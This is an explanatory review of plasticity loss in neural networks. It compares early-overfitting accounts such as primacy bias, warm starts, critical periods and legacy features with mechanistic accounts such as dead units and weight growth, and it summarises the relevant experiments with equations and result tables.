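# Early Overfitting and Mechanistic Explanations of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks

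## What is plasticity loss, and what are the two kinds of explanation?

Plasticity loss is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data after earlier training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Standard training methods assume a fixed collection of data, but many networks have to learn from non-stationary data, which change during training. For example, consumers' tastes shift, and a program that learns a game by playing it meets new situations as it improves.

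A network with a long training history often learns its next task worse than a network that starts from random weights, an effect called plasticity loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) traces the finding back to 2000, and *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists half a dozen papers from 2020 and 2021 that found it independently. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that, over long sequences of tasks, standard methods gradually lose plasticity until a deep network learns no better than a shallow one.

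Plasticity loss impairs a network's ability to learn new tasks, whereas catastrophic forgetting makes it worse at old ones. Plasticity loss is also not simply a shortage of capacity. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network with a billion weights may be able to represent a very rich class of functions and still be untrainable, because the training procedure cannot reach those functions from the current weights.

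A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The outputs of the inner layers are the network's features. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the gradient), and a rule called the optimiser uses these slopes to make small changes to the weights. When a ReLU unit outputs zero for an example, the slope for its incoming weights is also zero, so that example does not change them. Several explanations of plasticity loss start from this fact.

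### An old network against a fresh one

Plasticity loss only shows up in a comparison. Take two networks of the same design, one that has already gone through a series of tasks and one with random weights. Train both on the same new task, with the same optimiser and the same number of steps, and subtract the fresh network's final loss from the old network's. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, turn this subtraction into a general definition. In simplified notation:

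$$\text{plasticity loss} = L_{\text{new}}\big(\text{Train}(\theta_{\text{old}})\big) - L_{\text{new}}\big(\text{Train}(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a network's weights, $\text{Train}(\theta)$ for the weights after training on the new task starting from $\theta$, and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on the new task. A positive result means that the old network ended up worse, while a negative one means that its history helped. The full definition also allows the data and loss function to differ between tasks, and it allows interventions between tasks, such as resetting some weights to new random values. It measures only performance on the last task, so it does not measure forgetting.

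Lyle and colleagues' 2023 paper measures plasticity in a way that does not depend on which task comes next. At chosen points in training, they give the network two thousand steps from its current weights to fit nearly arbitrary targets, made by applying a very high-frequency sine function to a random network's outputs. The network's score is a fixed baseline minus the loss it reaches, and the change in plasticity is its current score minus its score at the start of training. The baseline cancels, leaving the fresh network's loss minus the current network's loss, which is Klein and colleagues' comparison with the sign reversed.

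Some studies measure plasticity loss against a model's own earlier performance. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens (word fragments) at a time, and after each full cycle they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. They compared each result with the same model's result after the first cycle, when it had already trained on forty billion tokens. Their smallest model, with 5 million weights outside its vocabulary table, got worse from then on, while one with 83 million got worse only after the seventh cycle. A model can decline by this measure and still learn Vietnamese faster than a network with random weights would.

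*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers measure plasticity in different ways. Its own measure is the fraction of its starting loss that a network removes in *k* training steps. Suppose that an old network begins a new task with a loss of 0.4 and ends at 0.2, while a fresh one begins at 2.0 and ends at 0.4. Subtracting one final loss from the other shows no loss of plasticity, because the old network ends lower. But the old network removed only 50 per cent of its starting loss and the fresh one removed 80 per cent, so by the paper's measure the old network is less plastic. A deficit against a fresh network is harder to establish than one against any other baseline, which matters when reading claims of plasticity loss that don't compare against a fresh network.

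### Trainability and generalisation

The loss in the formula can be measured on the training examples or on examples held back from training. Error on the training examples is called training error, and error on the held-back examples is called test error. A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental features, that it does badly on others. Trainability is the ability to reduce the training loss on new data, and generalisation is performance on data outside the training set. A network can lose generalisation while staying trainable.

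Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, distinguish three meanings of the claim that a network can no longer learn. The network may be unable to reduce the training loss, it may reduce it only slowly, or it may fit the training data perfectly but generalise worse than a fresh network. They studied only the last.

Two experiments illustrate the extremes. Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then drew new random labels and continued training. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, at its default settings, the network soon failed almost completely at a task that a fresh network could solve perfectly. This is a loss of trainability, since random labels leave nothing to generalise. By contrast, Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied warm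 starts, in which training continues from weights learned on earlier data. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and then on the whole set. The warm-started network did worse than one trained on everything from scratch, but only on held-back images; the difference did not show up in training accuracy. With Adam, it classified 74.4 per cent of held-back images correctly, against 78.0 per cent for the network trained from scratch. With plain gradient descent, the figures were 51.7 and 56.2 per cent.

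The terminology is not settled. Lyle and colleagues (2024) treat "plasticity" and "trainability" as synonyms. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) reserves "loss of plasticity" for difficulty reducing the training loss and uses "primacy bias" for poor generalisation on later tasks. According to *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), a network cannot adapt if its weights no longer change usefully, but it may keep updating and still fail to generalise its gains to unseen data.

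There is some evidence that the two failures have different causes. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) applied four techniques designed to preserve trainability to warm-started networks. The techniques made the training loss fall faster, but none improved test accuracy. In *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found opposite conditions behind the two failures. Internal representations collapse when training fails, while behaviour becomes increasingly chaotic when training succeeds but test accuracy falls.

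So the choice of measure affects which explanation an experimenter considers first. Low training error with high test error suggests overfitting, which by definition leaves training error low. Training error that does not fall suggests a fault in the learning process itself. We can learn rather little about one of these problems from evidence about the other.

### Why a reinforcement learning agent's data keep changing

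Much of the dispute concerns deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its environment (such as a video game screen), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Many agents also learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with distant rewards counting for less.

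Nobody supplies the correct values, so the agent has to construct its own training targets. After a step that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the next action and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, is the discount factor. This is a bootstrapped target: it contains the network's own estimate. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an estimate of 50 for the next state, the target is 50.5. If the network later raises that estimate to 60, the target for the very same step becomes 60.4. Most agents take the estimate from a slightly outdated copy of the network, which slows the drift without stopping it.

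Many agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per step in the environment. Klein and colleagues give 0.25 for DQN, the agent that made Atari games a standard test, and 1 for Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for simulated robots; some later Atari agents use ratios up to 16. With a high ratio, an agent learns more from each step, but early in training it makes many updates on very little data.

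Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a replay buffer exposes the agent to its first samples more than to recent ones. If the buffer keeps every item and samples uniformly, it holds $t$ items at step $t$, so each item's expected number of draws at that step is proportional to $1/t$. By step $T$, the expected total for an item added at step $i$ is about proportional to $\ln(T/i)$. After a million steps, an item from step 1,000 is therefore expected to have been sampled about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

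An agent's data change even when its environment does not. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) give three reasons in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An improving policy reaches states that the early, random one did not reach. The true value of a state depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy does. Bootstrapped targets also keep changing, even under a fixed policy.

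Training and test error are also harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because an agent is often scored in the same environment in which it learns. This is why Lyle and colleagues fit artificial targets on data from the agent's own buffer. A low score may mean that the network can no longer fit new targets, that it has overfitted, or that a poor policy is collecting poor data. It may also result from value divergence, in which the value estimates grow far too large. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) monitor value divergence alongside plasticity to tell the two apart.

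### Two accounts

One kind of explanation, the early-overfitting account, is that what a network learns first interferes with later learning. The network fits a small, unrepresentative set of early data too closely, and the features it forms persist after better data arrive. Nikishin and colleagues called this "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning agents. If this account is right, the content and order of the data matter a great deal, and a fresh network should learn well from the data that the old one cannot use. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers, and finds that this training mostly improves performance on problems the models already handled well. The "first experience" in that paper is all of a model's pre-training, which stretches the term well beyond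 a few hundred early samples.

The other kind of explanation, the mechanistic account, is that some measurable property of the network has degraded. Units may output zero for every input, so their weights receive no gradient. A layer's outputs may vary in only a few directions, which makes different inputs hard to tell apart. The weights may have grown so large that an ordinary update barely changes what the network does, or the loss may curve so sharply around them that training becomes unstable. On this account, the content of the early data matters less, because any training that brings a network into such a state will cause plasticity loss. Researchers can measure these properties, for example by counting inactive units or computing the size of the weights, and then intervene on one alone. The account is weaker on causation. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for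 Learning in an Evolving World*, object that earlier work often describes symptoms without explaining why gradient descent fails to recover from them. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured growing weights, dormant units and collapsed attention heads in their language models, but acknowledge that they found no decisive cause.

Klein and colleagues report that recent research has moved away from early overfitting towards measurable explanations of this second kind. That shift alone doesn't refute early overfitting, and only the experiments can show whether it failed as an explanation or was just harder to measure.

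## What did the first experiments with early training data show?

The idea that early data have a lasting effect on a neural network comes from psychology. Adults recognise and name words they learned in early childhood faster than words they learned later, which psychologists call the age-of-acquisition effect. Around 2000, some researchers asked whether small neural networks, which psychologists call connectionist models, show the same effect. Many doubted it, because catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning, seemed to suggest the opposite. Dohare and colleagues credit this literature with the first demonstration of plasticity loss.

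### Words learned early

Smith, Cottrell and Anderson, in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, trained a network with 20 input units, 15 hidden units and 20 output units to reproduce 200 random strings of 20 bits. All the strings were in the training data from the beginning. For each string, they recorded the epoch (one pass through the training data) when its error first fell below a threshold, and its error at the end of training. The two had an average correlation of 0.749 over ten runs, so strings the network learned sooner tended to end with smaller errors. The effect held when some strings appeared far more often than others, as words do in real speech.

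This does not quite show that being early helped. The network determined which strings came first, and it tended to start with those most like the rest of the set. It may have learned these strings both sooner and better because they were easier.

Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, avoided this problem by choosing the order themselves. They trained a network on one set of patterns, then added a second set and continued training on both. The early patterns kept their advantage. According to Monaghan and Ellis (2010), in *Modeling reading development*, differences in how often the network had seen each set could not explain the result. But the network needed continued practice on the early patterns, and it forgot them when the late patterns replaced them entirely.

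*A computational model of reading across development*, by Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne, describes two later explanations of the early advantage. In the first, a learner builds later representations on earlier ones, so what it learns first shapes what follows. In the second, the system is more plastic at the start and devotes more of its resources to early experience. Monaghan and Ellis use both. Weight changes become smaller as training goes on, and late items must also fit into an arrangement of weights that the early items produced. Continued training on the early items tends to preserve that arrangement. Researchers were proposing these explanations, as rivals and sometimes in combination, well before deep learning.

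The weight changes shrink because of the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which networks of that period usually applied to each unit's sum to give an output between 0 and 1. The training procedure calculates the changes to a unit's incoming weights by multiplying the unit's error by the slope of this function, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The slope is 0.25 for an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 for an output of 0.99, so the same error changes the weights about 25 times less. Training pushes outputs towards 0 and 1, where the slope is almost zero.

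Adding a small constant to the slope prevents this. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, report that a constant of 0.1 entirely removed the early advantage from their network. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had made a similar change, but the advantage remained in their network. Mermillod and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets may explain the difference, but they did not settle the question.

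The effect of early training also depended on how similar the early and late items were. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, trained a network to pronounce English words and found no lasting advantage for words that appeared mostly early in training. A network that can pronounce "cat" and "dog" has already learned most of what it needs to pronounce "cot". The advantage appeared only when the early and late words had little spelling or sound in common. Monaghan and Ellis objected that the "late" words had been in the training data from the start, though rarely, and so had helped to shape the network.

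Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, addressed that objection by withholding half of their 200 patterns for the first 750 of 5,000 epochs. The advantage for early patterns was largest when inputs and outputs had no systematic relation, as with objects and their names. It was very small when patterns shared parts with predictable outputs, as with spellings and their sounds. This fits the view that networks re-use early representations, which help with some later items and hinder others. Lost plasticity could also explain the result, because a network with little left to learn needs little plasticity, and this is the explanation Lambon Ralph and Ehsan give.

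### Blurred images and critical periods

Deep-learning researchers came to the question through a different biological analogy, the critical period in early life when poor sensory input can do permanent damage. For example, a child who has cataracts removed late may never regain normal sight in the affected eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained a network on the blurred images for a while, followed by 160 epochs on the sharp ones.

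If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp images. Achille and colleagues then blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and little or no harm late in training.

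Turning the pictures upside down early in training did no lasting harm, and neither did permuting the labels so that, for example, every cat was labeled a ship. Replacing the early pictures with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures.

The differences make sense if they depend on which features the network forms. Permuted labels leave the pictures intact, so the network learns useful features and afterwards only has to reconnect them to the right answers. Upside-down pictures have the same small-scale statistics as upright ones, and noise gives the network no misleading information about real pictures. Blurred pictures, however, train the network as if fine detail did not exist. Achille and colleagues found only smooth filters, which respond to coarse patterns, in the first layer, and when the sharp pictures came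 too late the network never developed filters for fine detail.

They also measured what was happening inside the network, using Fisher information. This is a measure of how much the network's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. They summed it over all the weights:

$$\text{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\,\|\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\|^2\,\big]$$

Here $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ for picture $x$, $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The total rose steeply in the first epochs and then fell while accuracy kept improving, and the network was most sensitive to blur around the time the total peaked. In a network trained on sharp pictures, most of the information was in the middle layers. Blur shifted it to the upper layers. The information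 moved back if sharp pictures arrived early enough. Otherwise it stayed in the upper layers, which Achille and colleagues call a loss of "Information Plasticity". The experiments do not show that these changes in the information cause the damage, because they varied only the data and the training settings and never the information itself.

It is less certain whether the damage is permanent. In the main experiment, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, fell by 3 per cent every epoch. After 100 epochs of blur it had fallen to about 5 per cent of its initial value, so the network could make only small changes when training on the sharp pictures began. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was a fiftieth of the usual starting rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*,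 reproduced the damage in an 18-layer network, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp pictures were introduced. Most of the damage disappeared, and larger reset values gave better recovery.

### Warm starts: early data that are merely few

Ash and Adams found that early data can do lasting harm because there is too little of it, even if the pictures are not blurred or otherwise flawed. In their warm-start experiment, the network first trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 pictures until it stopped improving. They also tested two simpler models. The table gives accuracies on held-out pictures, in per cent, and includes each warm-started model's accuracy before the second half was added.

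| Model | Optimiser | After the first half | Warm start, then all data | From scratch on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network | Gradient descent | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| 18-layer network | Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Three-layer network | Gradient descent | 37.2 | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| Three-layer network | Adam | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Logistic regression | Gradient descent | 37.9 | 39.6 | 40.5 |
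| Logistic regression | Adam | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |

The three-layer network gained almost nothing from the second half of the data. The 18-layer network gained more, but still less than it should have. Logistic regression, a simple model with no inner layers, lost less than a percentage point. Its loss function is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, so the starting point hardly matters in the long run.

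The size of the gap depended on the data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the 18-layer network with Adam reached 35.0 per cent after a warm start and 41.4 from scratch. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the figures were 93.5 and 93.6. The gap was wider when the first portion of data was smaller, and it grew over time when the pictures arrived a thousand at a time. Pre-training on one dataset before training on another often helped when the second was small, but starting from scratch was frequently better once the second was large enough.

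Overfitting to the first half could explain the gap, so Ash and Adams tried the usual remedy, regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They tested a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), a penalty on over-confident answers, and adversarial training, which uses slightly altered pictures designed to mislead the network. None fully closed the gap. The strongest weight penalty raised the warm-started network's accuracy from about 50 to 63.9 per cent, but it raised the fresh network's to 72.7. Adversarial training left the smallest gap, 2.4 points.

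Ash and Adams then looked at the gradients. At the start of the second round, the network already classifies the old pictures correctly and with high confidence, so those pictures produce very little loss and very small gradients. The new pictures produce much larger gradients, which for a time account for most of the change in the weights. A fresh network doesn't have this imbalance because it hasn't trained on any of the pictures.

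Their remedy, known as shrink and perturb, is a rule for setting the weights before each new round of training. It multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_i^{t} \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_i^{t-1} + p^t, \qquad p^t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Here $\theta_i^{t-1}$ is the weight after the previous round, $\lambda$ is the shrinkage factor, and $p^t$ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, while setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the noise, which gives a freshly initialized network.

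Shrinking a network's weights makes it less confident without changing its answers. In the simplest ReLU networks, which have no constant terms and no normalisation, multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the final outputs by $\lambda^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so the largest output stays the largest. Suppose that a three-layer network classifies an old picture into one of two classes, and that its output for the right class is 10 higher than for the wrong one. It gives the right class a probability of 99.995 per cent, and the loss is about 0.00005. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the difference falls to 2.16, the probability falls to about 90 per cent, and the loss rises to 0.11. The network still classifies the picture correctly, but the picture now produces a sizeable gradient again.

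When images arrived a thousand at a time, networks with $\lambda = 0.6$ were as accurate as freshly initialized ones and trained much faster. With stronger shrinking, they were more accurate than fresh networks and still trained faster. Shrinking only the last layer did not help. Networks given noise without shrinking reached 54.4 per cent accuracy after 165 minutes of training, while fresh networks reached 55.2 per cent after 34 minutes.

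Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training leaves the network unable to reach the solutions that would most naturally explain the data, and that balancing the gradients lets it reach them again. Settings that balanced the gradients better did close more of the gap. But the rule also shrinks the weights, which may help for other reasons, so its success does not show that the imbalance caused the gap.

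Dohare and colleagues apply a version of shrink and perturb at every training step, and in their tests it preserved plasticity over thousands of two-class image tasks. When they added new classes to a single growing task, it reduced the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reruns the warm-start experiment and finds that shrink and perturb sometimes beats a fresh start in a large image network but helps only slightly in small ones. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses the same idea to start a larger language model from a smaller one. Only one of the variants it compares matches or beats the convergence of a model trained from scratch. That variant shrinks the old weights, fills the new positions with zeros and adds noise.

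### Damage before the network has fitted its data

In ordinary overfitting, a network usually learns broad regularities first and the peculiarities of individual examples later, so stopping training early is a standard defence. Ash and Adams had hoped it would work here too. They saved a copy of the network every five epochs while training on the first half of the data, then continued training each copy on the full data. Even a few epochs on the first half lowered the final accuracy.

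Berariu and colleagues reproduced this with four optimisers. With Adam, 5 to 10 epochs on half the data produced a gap, before the network classified all its training images correctly. Longer first phases made the gap larger. Because the damage begins before the network has fully fitted the first half, and before anyone would have a reason to stop training, it is hard to attribute to overfitting in the ordinary sense. It could still be overfitting in a looser sense, in which the network settles early on patterns that happen to appear in a small sample.

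They also varied how the data arrived. Moving smoothly from half the data to all of it did not remove the gap, which Berariu and colleagues think may matter for reinforcement learning, where the data also shift gradually. Final accuracy was worse when they split the data into more stages or made the stages less alike by introducing different classes at different times. Wider and deeper networks still showed a significant gap.

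They then gave some layers new random weights after the first phase and kept the rest. To recover the accuracy of a fresh network, they had to reset the last four or five of the network's six parts, and keeping the remaining one or two did not speed up training. The harm therefore extended well below the output layer into the inner features, where one would look for legacy features, which are early features that a network keeps using although it could learn better ones.

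To explain this, Berariu and colleagues conjecture that training has two phases. Each training step has a finite size and uses a small random batch of examples, so training does not follow the loss smoothly downhill. In the early exploration phase, this noise bounces the weights between valleys of the loss until they land in one wide enough to hold them. In the refinement phase, they settle towards the bottom of that valley. Wide valleys are thought to generalise better than narrow ones because small changes to the weights change the loss less there.

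A pre-trained network has already learned to ignore many details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the backgrounds of pictures. In a fresh network, these details add noise to the gradients, which helps it explore. The conjecture is that the pre-trained network has less of this noise, so it explores less and ends in a narrower valley. Achille and colleagues had also found narrower valleys in networks trained on blurred pictures, but they warned that the narrowness might be a by-product, because the early phase had already largely determined the networks' performance.

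If too little noise is the problem, larger steps should help, because they amplify whatever noise remains. Berariu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times larger in the second phase, and the gap shrank substantially. They suggest some of it remained because a constant high rate prevents the network from settling at the end. Others have since closed the gap completely. Pawlak did so by resetting the learning rate to its initial value, after warm-starting a network on only 1,000 pictures. Lyle and colleagues did so by raising the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the weights it changes.

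Larger steps may help simply by overwriting what the network learned in the first phase, however. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both rounds of training, and some of their warm-started networks generalised as well as fresh ones. But those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, so the warm start saved little time, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights.

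## Do networks keep reusing features they learned from early data?

Berariu and colleagues had to reset most of an image classifier's layers to undo the effects of a warm start, so much of the damage must lie in the inner features. Igl and colleagues proposed the legacy-feature hypothesis to explain why later training on better data may not repair them. Under this hypothesis, a network tends to reuse its existing features when the data change, because new ones take time to learn. If the old features generalise poorly, perhaps because the network fitted them to a small or uniform sample, the harm is permanent unless new ones replace them. The hypothesis is compatible with catastrophic forgetting, since a network can lose its old answers while keeping the features that produced them.

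Suppose the first few hundred pictures a network trains on show ships only on open sea. A large blue area is then a good sign of a ship. When pictures of birds against a blue sky are added later, blue is still a helpful clue, so the network may learn extra features for the exceptions and never learn the shape of a hull.

Igl and colleagues drew two predictions from the hypothesis. Early features should do harm only if they are relevant to the later task but suboptimal, because a network will not reuse irrelevant features and loses nothing by reusing optimal ones. A network that keeps suboptimal features should also rely on more features, because each one separates the classes less cleanly.

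### Altering the first thousand epochs

They first established that temporary changes in the data could do lasting harm. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs, and for the first 1,000 they altered the training data in one of three ways. Each was a loose imitation of what a reinforcement learning agent meets:

- **Growing dataset:** The network started with a small fraction of the pictures and received more after every epoch, as an agent reaches new states when its policy improves. The number of updates per epoch stayed the same.
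- **Wrong labels:** Every label started out wrong, and a fixed number were corrected after each epoch. This imitates a value function with a consistent bias.
- **Noisy labels:** This was similar, but the wrong labels were drawn afresh every epoch, like a value function whose errors fluctuate.

All the networks then trained for 1,500 epochs on the full, correct dataset.

| Alteration in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
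|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Noisy labels | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18 | 23.4 |

Every network fitted its training images almost perfectly, and the small differences in training error are within measurement uncertainty. But test error was 14 to 58 per cent higher than in the unaltered case. The growing dataset raised it the most, even though all its labels were correct.

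These results concern generalisation and are only weak evidence about trainability. The networks could still fit the final data, and Igl and colleagues did not test whether the networks could keep fitting new tasks in sequence.

Test accuracy had levelled off by the end, so Igl and colleagues call the effect permanent. But they used a constant and rather low learning rate of 0.0003, as is common in reinforcement learning. Berariu and colleagues and Pawlak reduced similar damage with larger learning rates, so the effect may be permanent only under such settings.

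### Mediocre features do more harm than useless ones

Igl and colleagues tested the prediction about relevance with a simpler, two-phase experiment. They trained a network for 700 epochs on an altered dataset that stayed the same throughout, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. They varied the fraction of unaltered data in the first phase from almost none to all of it, so the early features ranged from nearly useless to optimal.

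They measured the relevance of the early features with a linear probe. After the first phase, they froze every layer except the last, trained a new last layer on the full dataset, and recorded its accuracy on the test images, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

Early features that supported about 30 per cent accuracy hardly affected the network's final performance. Features that supported about 60 per cent lowered it markedly, but this drop disappeared as the features approached the optimum. Final accuracies ranged from roughly 76 to 88 per cent. The drop occurred at a much smaller fraction of unaltered data when the first phase used fewer pictures than when it used altered labels, presumably because even a small, correctly labelled sample teaches some relevant features.

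This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because if worse early data always did more harm, we would see a steady decline instead. Gradient size may help explain the pattern. A network with useless features starts the second phase by misclassifying most pictures, so it receives large gradients that rewrite its features, much as they would in a fresh network. A network with mediocre features already classifies many pictures correctly, so it receives smaller gradients.

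Lee and colleagues later ran a similar experiment, in which the first phase used 10 to 100 per cent of the pictures and up to half of the labels were random. With half the labels random, their ResNet-18 ended with 69 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a first phase on a tenth of the pictures, 66 per cent after a fifth, and 75 per cent after all of them, so the smallest sample was not the most harmful. But with a different network on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, every reduction in the first sample lowered accuracy, which fell from 30 to 12 per cent. Because at most half the labels were random, Lee and colleagues did not test nearly useless labels.

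To test the prediction about the number of features, Igl and colleagues computed the singular values of a matrix containing the final network's inner representations of all 10,000 test pictures. Singular values measure how strongly the representations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and they treated each direction as one feature. The singular values fell off more slowly in networks that had started with mediocre features, so these networks relied on more directions, as predicted. This is a correlation, and poor generalisation might produce the same pattern for other reasons. The result does contrast with explanations based on a collapse in feature rank, in which a damaged network uses too few directions.

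### Do these results rule out dead units?

Igl and colleagues also argued from the two-phase experiment that the poor test accuracy was not mainly due to a mechanistic loss of flexibility. Early training might have caused such a loss, for example by leaving the network with dead units, which output zero for every input, or saturated units, whose outputs are stuck near the limit of their range. But networks that started with useless features recovered well, even though they had trained for just as many epochs on even worse data. If lost flexibility were the main cause, Igl and colleagues reasoned, these networks should have suffered too.

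The argument depends on the assumption that nearly useless data would produce about as many dead units as mediocre data, and Igl and colleagues did not report counting dead units. The assumption is doubtful when the first dataset is tiny. A network can memorise a handful of pictures quickly, after which the gradients almost vanish and the weights change little. Wrong labels are a fairer test, because memorising thousands of them requires much larger weight changes.

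Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels can silence units. They trained a 14-layer classifier on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 different pictures with either real or random labels. Between the two phases, they rescaled the weights to their original overall size, so weight growth could not explain the results. The first phase sped up later training with some settings, but slowed it with a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes. In the slower case, activity in the later layers dropped sharply just after the switch to new data and did not recover. In smaller networks, making the layers wider reduced the harm.

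Maennel and colleagues mainly studied the speed of training, so their slowdown is closer to a loss of trainability than to the effect Igl and colleagues observed. Still, it shows that useless early data can leave a network with inactive units under some settings. They also found that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with the main directions in which the pictures vary, which speeds up later learning. A network may therefore reuse part of what it learned even when the labels were meaningless.

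Other evidence supports the conclusion of Igl and colleagues, if not their argument. Lee and colleagues first trained a network on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images with half the labels random. This warm-started network later reached 70.4 per cent test accuracy, against 83.5 for a fresh one. Giving dormant units new random weights every five epochs did not help, with accuracy at 68.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent correlation, across datasets and networks, between final test accuracy and the size of the weights, the share of zero activations or the feature rank. However, they measured these three properties at the end of the first phase, so they would have missed units that became inactive after the switch, as in the experiments of Maennel and colleagues.

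Lyle and colleagues reported a more mixed result in 2025, when they gave different layers of a warm-started classifier different learning rates. The settings that produced more dead units overall also produced larger gaps in test accuracy. But networks warm-started on smaller datasets could have relatively more dead units without having a large gap.

Dead units therefore probably do not explain most of the harm in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but the two-phase test alone does not establish this. The test also cannot show whether dead units matter when a network fails to fit its training data at all.

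### Why old features survive

Lyle and colleagues also measured how much features change in a warm-started network. They trained a classifier for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 epochs on the full dataset. To track the features, they recorded how much the similarities between the images' internal representations changed and how many units switched between zero and non-zero outputs.

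At the start of the second phase, they returned the learning rate to a high value. When they also kept the weights from growing, the features changed substantially and the final test accuracy did not depend on the size of the first dataset. When the weights could grow, updates of similar size changed the features less, and the final test accuracy still depended on the size of the first dataset. So early features seem to survive at least partly because ordinary updates are too small relative to the weights to replace them. This explanation gives the legacy-feature hypothesis a measurable mechanism, which the original experiments lacked.

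### Teaching a fresh network

Igl and colleagues had a different remedy, which was to train a new network on the old network's predictions without reusing its features. They first tested this method, a form of distillation, on CIFAR-10. Each poorly generalising network from the 2,500-epoch experiment served as a "teacher" and labelled each training image with its most likely predicted class. A freshly initialised "student" then trained only on those labels for 1,000 epochs. The students matched the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data throughout.

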